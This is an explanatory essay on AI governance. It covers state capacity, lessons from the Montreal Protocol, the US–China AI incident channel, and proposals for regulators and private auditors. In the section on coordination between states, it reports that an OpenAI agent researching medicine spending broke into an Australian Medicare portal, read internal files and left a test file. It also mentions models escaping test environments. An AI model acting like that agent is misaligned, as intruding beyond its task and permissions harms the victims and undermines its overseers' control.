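Elected governments have already used automation badly. Bullock and colleagues describe how the US tax agency's software starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for it to process. Black single mothers have faced a disproportionate share of these audits, while richer people's complicated returns were harder to check. More capable AI might reduce the disparity if the government chose to use it to check complicated returns too.

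Australia's Robodebt scheme was worse. From 2015 the government crudely averaged people's incomes and used the results to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. It took years, but the courts and press forced the government to stop and repay the money, and a royal commission exposed what officials had known. A Chinese citizen in the same position would have had much less help from courts or the press.

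Competition may push democracies to strengthen their states whether or not restraints on state power are ready. *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) studied the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and found that governments invested more in their own powers, including gathering information and directing industry, when leaders saw a sharper AI rivalry. Wang chose only countries that had strengthened their states, so the comparison cannot prove that rivalry caused this, but the pattern is plausible. The American order that suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that an elected government can also use strong powers without publishing its reasons.

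Keeping the state weak would also be risky. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* argues that, by default, slow governments will fragment or retreat to a few core functions as AI changes the economy. Private companies or criminals could then hold powers that voters don't control. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a short version of the argument, in which Bullock compares democracies to someone on a high wire who can fall off either side.

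### Fast on content, untested on danger

China makes rules very quickly, but there is less evidence about how quickly it responds to a warning about a frontier model. On 1 September 2026, 47 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, a senior CAC official called for vigilance over models that break out of test environments. The EU's AI Office had sent its first formal questions to companies eight days earlier. The comparison is rough because OpenAI does not offer its models in China, but it does not suggest that China was quicker.

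China has considerable expertise, though much of it is in laboratories and think tanks that have no authority over companies. Its government is the least accountable of the four, and China was the least trusted of the powers in Pew's survey. Surveys inside China usually find high trust in the central government, but respondents may not feel free to express distrust.

China has shown that it will impose heavy costs on its own companies, which the American accord does not do. So far it has done so mostly to control information and protect children, both of which serve the party's immediate interests. The mandatory standard on agents will better test whether China can make long-term choices, particularly if the standard would delay a Chinese model that was about to overtake an American one.

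## Coordination between states: from the Montreal Protocol to the US–China AI dialogue

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later.

The agent had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament. The agent then got into Medicare's statistics portal, read parts of internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking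 a government website. The harm was minor, but such a slow warning could have been disastrous if the agent had damaged a hospital's systems.

| Period in 2026 | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach (18 June) to discovery by OpenAI (11 August) | 54 | Prompt checks of what agents did during tests |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email (10 September) | 30 | A legal deadline for warning victims |
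| Email to the Prime Minister's office (19 September) | 9 | A named government contact for AI incidents |

A reporting deadline would not have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI did not know about the breach. It found the breach only when it searched for misbehaviour by its agents after the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia had not noticed either. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

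OpenAI spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", in its words (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to warn people even when it had only partial information. If Australia had imposed the five-day deadline that the EU's code of practice sets for serious cyber breaches, OpenAI would have had to give its warning by 16 August, 25 days sooner than it did, though its lawyers might have argued that this breach was not serious. The EU code was little use to Australia, because companies report to the AI Office in Brussels, and no treaty obliges the office to tell other governments.

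The Australian government was mostly to blame for the last nine days, although OpenAI contributed by writing to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and took the portal offline on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office both heard on 19 September. A legal deadline might not have made Services Australia much quicker. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, auditors found that it had processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

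The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents and plans an AI safety law for 2027. Compulsory reporting should work for a company with customers and an office in Australia. But OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents like this one, and a small country cannot easily punish a foreign company that does not report incidents. Governments would need an agreement making each of them responsible for warning the others about its own companies' agents.

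### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful agreement of this general kind. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in fridges and aerosol cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has stopped making almost all the chemicals on the treaty's list. Scientists expect the ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

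Countries usually have reason to stay out of an environmental treaty, because they can enjoy the benefits while others bear the costs. The Montreal Protocol countered this incentive by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and later restricted imports of products containing CFCs. A non-member that sold fridges abroad therefore risked losing both its supply of chemicals and its customers. It could avoid these restrictions by joining or by proving that it obeyed the same limits.

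China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Both expected many more of their people to buy fridges, which then used chemicals the treaty restricted, and rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, such as new equipment for a factory that switched to a safer chemical. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund, a small sum for a treaty that every country obeys or nearly obeys.

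The treaty also requires its members to review the limits at least every four years, using reports by expert panels. One panel of scientists assesses the ozone layer, and another of engineers, many of them from industry, judges which uses of a chemical companies could already replace. This made it harder for a manufacturer to claim that a substitute was impossible when a competitor's engineers had one working.

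Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which binds all of them about six months after formal notice, without parliaments having to ratify it. The original treaty only required members to halve CFC production by 1999. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment and ratification. The Commission's power to change the computing threshold in the EU AI Act is similar, but it works within one legal system instead of across nearly 200.

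### What AI lacks

In 1987 fairly few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Frontier AI looks similarly concentrated today, with about ten leading developers and even fewer makers of advanced chips. But an AI capability becomes much easier to copy after it is first developed, which was not true of a CFC factory. In AISI's cyber tests, open models have trailed closed ones by only four to seven months, so an agreement among ten companies might soon need to cover thousands.

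CFCs also had substitutes, or at least good prospects of them. DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop some in about five years if regulation created a market. People who bought fridges did not care which chemical cooled them. With AI, customers are often paying for the dangerous ability itself. A company that uses a model to find flaws in its software wants the same skill that a criminal wants. Narrower models could replace general ones for some jobs, but customers would notice the difference.

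Cheating on CFCs is also fairly easy to detect, because the chemicals end up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, without entering any factories there. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. An AI training run, by contrast, releases nothing that foreign scientists can sample. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a model to design weapons or recommending videos.

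Advanced chips come from so few suppliers that governments can restrict access to them, which gives governments something like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access, including to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, China cannot get the controls lifted by accepting safety limits, so the controls may slow it down but give it no reason to be careful.

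### Joint tests and UN panels

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU began building some of the technical groundwork for an agreement by founding the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

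In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean evaluators ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, and learned that small differences in method could change the results. Governments need consistent methods because if two of them get different scores from the same model, they will struggle to agree on whether it has crossed a limit. Later exercises compared models' behaviour in ten languages and tested agents. In late 2024, the British and American institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

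The network cannot compel anyone, and its members' cooperation depends on politics. In September 2026, the White House reportedly held up the British institute's access to new American models. If the closest allies in the network argue over who sees a model first, the network is unlikely to invite a Chinese institute soon.

The United Nations includes almost every country but has less technical access. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy and left military AI out of its remit. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, while the United States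 and Paraguay voted against.

The AI panel resembles the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel, but it is not part of a treaty. Ozone scientists knew that the protocol's member states would use their findings to set the next limits, whereas the AI panel reports to a meeting that does not set limits. Its findings could still help governments without their own experts, including those that distrust both Washington and Beijing, by giving them a common account of the risks.

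### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so an agreement between their governments would matter more than anything the UN is likely to produce soon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss an emergency channel, but the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

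The Trump administration let the talks lapse until Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in spring 2026. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first round of a new AI dialogue, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. It took place during trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

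Neither government has said what counts as an incident for the planned channel or who will answer the phone. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times), the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital.

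Suppose an American company's test agent gets into the control system of a Chinese power station. The company has to notice and tell officials in Washington, who have to judge the incident serious enough to report and persuade Beijing it was an accident. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents. Emil Michael's committee at the White House only began designing such a system in October. If the warning traveled as slowly as it did in the Medicare case, Chinese engineers would probably find the intruder first and could reasonably take it for an attack.

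It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, where they attended the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Before they met, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The meeting apparently did not replace the November exchange, since a 24 November commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still listed the next dialogue as due that month. United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the round for 27 November, but neither government seems to have published an account of it since.

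The Shenzhen meeting produced little that anyone could check. Trump said afterwards that minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but that he and Xi had not discussed what they would be, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz). On 20 November he announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or dates. Even so, this was a change for Trump, who had argued for months that regulation would help China win.

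The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, as described by Bessent, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That would go beyond the 2024 accord on nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Human involvement could also be as limited as a general taking ten minutes to approve a computer's list of 500 targets, which would reassure few people.

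### Why a rival might refuse to hold back

Some people think any serious restraint would be irrational while the US and China are competing. Bessent says keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese experts are no keener to slow down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, told a Hong Kong forum that development matters most, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He spoke in the week after 30 November, when Amodei and Altman published essays urging caution.

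A simple example shows why each side might reason this way. Two states each decide whether to hold back from building a dangerous kind of AI or race to build it. Each cell gives invented scores for how good the outcome is, first for state A and then for state B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

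Now suppose the states can inspect each other, with a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating early enough for the other state to catch up. If that happens, both are racing again and each gets 1. If B keeps its promise, A can now expect 2.5 from cheating (the average of 1 and 4), which is less than the 3 it gets by holding back. In this example, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of detecting cheating in time is more than one in three.

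Even with verification, A needs some trust in B. If A holds back and B cheats, A can expect only 0.5, compared with 1 if it had raced from the start. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, that threshold falls to about 6 per cent. Good inspectors can therefore make an agreement possible between governments that deeply distrust each other.

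Inspectors may see too much. Wilkinson and colleagues argue in their March 2026 Chatham House paper that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. American companies are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. Checks on chips and electricity would reveal less confidential information but would also detect fewer violations.

The example also assumes that the race is worth winning. If governments came to believe that the winner would probably lose control of its AI, the 4 might fall to 2, and each state would hold back if it expected the other to. Ozone policy was easier still, because an American government analysis found that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Evidence of danger can therefore change what governments want, and shared testing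 is one way to produce it.

### Agreements that need less trust

Rivals can also start with promises that are easy to check or that they have little reason to break. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance. The three countries left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Testing moved underground and the arms race continued, but the ban greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that people were breathing and drinking.

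A promise to warn a rival about an accident is of the second kind. If an American AI agent accidentally got into a Chinese power station's computer systems, Washington would gain almost nothing by staying silent and would risk retaliation. Gong Ke, another speaker at the Hong Kong forum, opposed slowing AI down but suggested compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. A channel for reporting incidents therefore seems achievable even if a joint slowdown does not.

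One objection to small agreements is that they make governments look busy and reduce the pressure for bigger ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that the US–China relationship can support, according to VOA. If he is right, refusing a modest channel would leave two nuclear powers without an agreed way to explain a rogue agent, and would not produce a better treaty. Setting up the channel would also require Chinese and American officials to name contacts, define terms and exchange technical information, which a larger agreement would need too.

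### Would a crisis break the deadlock?

Wilkinson and colleagues are less hopeful about gradual progress. They argue that governments may accept binding rules quickly only after an AI disaster makes the harm of doing nothing too obvious to ignore. A disaster leaves less time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. Whether good rules follow depends on the institutions, experts and monitoring already in place. They therefore want governments to draft treaties now, agree on which risks are unacceptable, give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and prepare ways to shut models down.

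One of their case studies is the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. It fits the theory well because the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from leading economies meet, had existed since 1974. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and by December 2010 the committee had published rules that more than doubled the minimum amount of high-quality capital banks had to hold against losses. Without the committee, governments would probably have spent those two years negotiating which countries should take part.

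However, experts and institutions were already in place before the crisis, and they still got the rules badly wrong. The committee's previous rules, Basel II, had let large banks use their own models to judge how much capital they needed. The urgency also faded after the crisis, and although supervisors agreed on the last part of Basel III in 2017 with a start date of 2022, they later postponed the start to 2023. The United States, Britain and the EU all missed that date.

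The other relevant case is WannaCry, ransomware that locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack strengthened national cyber authorities and helped clarify what state behaviour was unacceptable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then seven months old, could help hospitals straight away, which supports Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to build institutions early.

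But WannaCry is weak evidence that a crisis produces international agreement. Six weeks later, a group of government experts at the UN failed to agree on how international law applies to cyber-attacks. Days later, another attack, NotPetya, used the same flaw in Windows and caused about $10 billion of damage. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The financial crisis had hurt all the main governments, and none had wanted it. Cyber-attacks, by contrast, are useful to some of the states that would have to ban them, and so is powerful AI.

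The paper also mentions the Chernobyl accident, which may be the best guide to an AI incident channel. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on notification the year before. The Soviet Union signed because the duty did not stop it from building reactors or weapons.

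These cases support the advice to prepare more strongly than the prediction about crises. Prepared institutions helped each time, but a disaster produced lasting international rules only when the main governments wanted roughly the same thing. Disasters are not always necessary either. Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole and before anyone could identify a victim. American and Chinese officials were likewise discussing an emergency channel by May 2026, after Anthropic had announced what a model could do but weeks before an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal.

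Waiting for a disaster is also riskier with AI than with banks. A useful crisis has to be bad enough to frighten governments but mild enough to leave them in control, and nobody can control how severe it will be. A crisis might also set the rivals against each other. Washington and London took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, but if an AI agent crippled a power grid, leaders might have only hours to decide whether it was acting on a government's orders.

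Governments could adapt the nuclear notification convention to AI, agree on a list of contacts and rehearse a call. These preparations would be inexpensive and would not slow any company down, but the neglect of pandemic preparation before 2020 suggests that many governments will not make them.

### Warnings without verification

Coordination is strongest among allies. Their institutes have tested models together and compared methods, but American officials can still interrupt the cooperation. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but have not publicly shown that they can deliver those warnings. No government yet lets another verify what its AI companies are building. The Montreal Protocol is far ahead on verification, though its members had a much easier job.

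An international agreement can achieve only what each government has the speed and expertise to carry out. Australian officials needed five days after OpenAI's email to take one outdated website offline, and a foreign government's warning would have gone through the same agency. Australia did better on accountability. Within four weeks of the email, a parliamentary committee had questioned an OpenAI executive in public, and in November a minister released almost 100 pages of messages that embarrassed both the government and the company. Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments can yet examine their channel in the same way.

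## Proposals to build the missing capacity: public agencies, private overseers and AI tools

A government that cannot judge frontier models could hire people who can, license private bodies to inspect them, or give some of the work to AI systems. All three ideas have serious advocates, and American states have begun to legislate for private AI auditors. Each option still requires public officials who can judge the quality of the work.

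### Preparing to regulate later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argue for building up public agencies first. (Charlie Bullock is not the Bullock who co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*.) Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules on AI for now but to spend lavishly on the ability to write and enforce good ones later.

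These proposals assume that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions that could provide it take years to build.

The last assumption matters most. Suppose a new regulator needs three years to hire staff, set up secure testing and get its legal powers, and clear evidence of danger appears one year before serious harm (both figures are invented). A government that waits for the evidence will have its regulator two years after the harm. To have it ready in time, the government would have to start two years before the evidence appeared. Three years is plausible, since the EU's AI Office took about two years just to reach the size announced for its opening.

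If the prediction is wrong, building capacity early also wastes less than writing detailed rules early. People who know how to test models will be useful under almost any rule, even if the detailed rules written for today's models turn out to be useless for tomorrow's.

Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They argue that even a measure with a 5 per cent chance of helping would repay its cost a thousand times over. A $1 billion measure would then have to be worth $20 trillion if it worked. A change as large as the Industrial Revolution could involve such sums, but it is hard to believe that any single hiring programme would affect it that much. The spending would still be justified if the measure were worth more than $20 billion when it worked. A more practical limit is that few people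 can evaluate frontier models, so spending beyond the first billion might mostly raise their salaries.

### What governments would build

Many proposed measures would give officials better information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send the government more sensitive material, such as test results and details of their security arrangements. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule before Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Once reporting worked, independent auditors would check whether the companies' policies were adequate and whether the companies followed them.

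Whistleblowers would give agencies information that companies leave out. California protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, but its 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A salesperson who learned that a model could help make a weapon might have no protection, because selling the model might be legal. A bipartisan bill in Congress would protect anyone at an AI company who told the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger. American railway workers already have similar protection.

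Winter and Bullock also want Congress to write the federal testing centre into law and fund it properly, and they want governments to subsidise independent evaluators. To find staff, they suggest a "reserve corps" of industry experts whom officials could call in during an emergency. Britain's AISI has shown that a government can recruit such people, but Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

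Their last important measure is to let agencies update legal definitions. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading system. An agency could have lowered the threshold without another bill. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned of a similar problem with thresholds based on computing power, such as the EU's. The drawback is that unelected officials decide which companies the law covers.

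### Who gains from waiting

The programme would suit a company that wanted to put off regulation very well. Winter and Bullock themselves say it would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies and that taxpayers would pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the principle of the Biden reporting rule. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, discussed industry convenience with Bullock in its podcast *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*.

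Winter and Bullock reply that people who favour strict rules should support these measures anyway, because those rules have no realistic chance of passing soon. That is reasonable, although legislators who have voted for a reporting law may feel that they have already dealt with AI.

Parts of the industry have since called for stricter regulation than Winter and Bullock proposed. In June 2026 Amodei called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory testing by outsiders and the power to block a release, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators. It is odd that Winter and Bullock's cautious approach to regulation would require less of AI companies than the head of one proposes, though they published their essay in April, before the attack on Hugging Face.

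The larger problem is deciding when to stop waiting. Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when AI is advanced enough to regulate. Companies can always say it is too early, and they have plenty of money to promote that view. The essay mentions a remedy, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event happens. For example, a legislature could decide now that compulsory testing will begin once public evaluators find that a model can complete a particular kind of cyber-attack without help. People would then argue about a test result rather than about whether to start writing a law. Depending on the attack chosen, Claude Mythos Preview might already have triggered such a rule in spring 2026.

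### The danger of powers kept in reserve

Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government with more power will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their programme for this reason. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for wars and foreign enemies against an American company over a contract disagreement. A testing laboratory is much harder to abuse than such powers. They also suggest banning officials from using AI systems that will carry out illegal orders.

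Their other safeguard is weaker, because it relies on Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous agencies, and in the Anthropic dispute the administration was the problem. According to a reader's comment under Bullock's article, the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If so, Congress will find it harder to create an expert regulator that outlasts an administration.

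Leaving coercive powers out of the programme also doesn't stop a frightened government from using coercion, as the export order against Fable 5 showed. A narrow power to suspend a model, with a prompt hearing like those medical device makers get, would be less dangerous than that order. The risk of abuse is therefore a reason to draft emergency powers carefully and in advance.

### Why agencies with money still fail to deliver

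More money and better powers may achieve little if an agency's procedures get in the way. Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, calls the usual problem the "cascade of rigidity". A law gives officials some discretion, but each layer of the bureaucracy interprets the law more strictly than the one above, because nobody gets into trouble for being too careful.

Her main example is a federal law on computer security. It lists about 300 protective measures, from which a competent team should choose those that suit its software. In practice the team usually has to implement all 300, which can add months or years and takes time away from testing. Several managers have to approve the launch, and few of them know enough to say which measures are unnecessary. To use invented figures, if eight people must agree and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of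 accepting a sensible exception, it will be approved only 43 per cent of the time.

Hiring works much the same way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a contest to find flaws in the Pentagon's software. The team that ran the contest encouraged him to apply for a job, but personnel staff rejected him because his CV listed programming tools they did not recognise instead of the phrases in the job description. They advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

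A higher salary would not have helped Cable, so Winter and Bullock are right to ask for new hiring methods as well as more money. Some of these methods need no new law. Pahlka says the rules already let experts assess job applicants, although many officials believe they don't. She also says that a federal pilot that tried this hired better people.

Her account poses a bigger problem for definitions that agencies are meant to update. She cites a Government Accountability Office finding that agencies take four years on average to make a rule through the usual public notice and comment process. If AI somehow kept improving at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, by the time officials had revised one definition, models could complete cyber tasks more than a thousand times longer than when the revision began. An agency can keep up only if the legislature also gives it a faster procedure,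 as the EU did for its computing threshold.

Pahlka wants legislators to ask struggling agencies which constraints to remove, instead of issuing more orders. This is good advice, but many of the constraints exist for a reason. The civil service rules that hindered Cable descend from nineteenth-century reforms meant to stop politicians from giving government jobs to their allies. An administration that wanted to revive that practice would also welcome more discretion in hiring.

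She also shows that good public services can earn trust. The US tax agency built a free online filing tool with its own developers, and 86 per cent of the users who answered a survey said it had increased their trust in the agency. These people had chosen to try the tool, so they may have been easier to please than most taxpayers. The Trump administration dropped the tool before the 2026 filing season. Capacity that takes years to build can be lost in one budget, and radical optionality offers no real way to prevent this.

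### Private regulators with a public licence

Governments that cannot hire enough experts could authorise private auditors or certifiers to do most of the inspecting, an approach called delegated oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a detailed version.

Under his plan, a public commission would license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards. An AI developer could choose one, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by customers who misused its models. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its regulator withdrew the certificate because the developer had broken the rules.

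The protection would persuade companies to join. Suppose a developer sees a 1 per cent chance each year that a court will make it pay $5 billion because a customer used its model in a cyber-attack. Protection would be worth about $50 million a year to the developer, so it would willingly pay $10 million to be audited. But if courts usually blame the customer and the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the protection is worth $5 million and the developer will probably stay out. The plan therefore works best where the law already makes developers liable, even though it removes that liability for those who join.

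Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern developers. He argues that nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its network, and AI has even more uses than a telephone. He also points out that only about half the money awarded in such cases reaches victims, compared with about 85 per cent in the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. But he does not propose a similar scheme for AI, so someone harmed by a certified model could usually sue only the person who misused it, who might be untraceable or broke. Ball would accept a milder version of his proposal, with full protection only below a limit such as $500 million of property damage. That would be better, because developers would keep a financial reason to prevent the worst disasters.

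Ball's protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as an attack on outsiders by a model that escapes during an internal test. So a certificate would not have shielded OpenAI from a lawsuit over Hugging Face.

With several regulators to choose from, developers might all pick the most lenient. Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the protection of every company it certified. A careful developer would then avoid a regulator with careless clients. But the commission may not dare to use this power if one regulator certifies most of the industry. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, leaving four large firms. Three years later prosecutors settled a tax case against one of the four, KPMG, partly because they feared it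 would collapse too.

Yearly audits are also slow for this industry. Ball himself notes that developers update models almost weekly, so a certificate could be about 50 updates out of date before the next audit.

### What the states enacted

| Law | Does it make developers hire an outside auditor? | Public check on the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | A state agency can suspend or end an auditor's special status |
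| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The agency can investigate auditors and remove them from its register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | State officials can read the audit reports |
| New York RAISE Act | No | None |

California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's proposal. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, employed Ball as a fellow when he wrote his paper. An early draft would have given developers with certified models a legal presumption in their favour in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission to set safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set standards for everything from hospitals to banks.

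The version that became law in September 2026 omits both the presumption and the commission. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show that they have the expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. Developers do not have to hire these organizations. If someone sues a developer, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the developer can cite it in court, but this is a weaker incentive than Ball proposed. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it the first such AI safety law in the nation.

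Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out certain audits to register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the state's Attorney General. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state accountancy board. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so an auditor could still hope for an offer soon afterward, though a general ban on conflicts of interest might cover the worst cases.

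The registration rule applies to audits that test compliance with state law, and state law has so far created little demand for them. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit, despite several attempts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Illinois did the reverse with SB 315, which applies to developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As in California, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but they must also pay an outside auditor to check each year whether they are following the law. Auditors get access to whatever they reasonably need, and their reports must describe any important departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and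 the company must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

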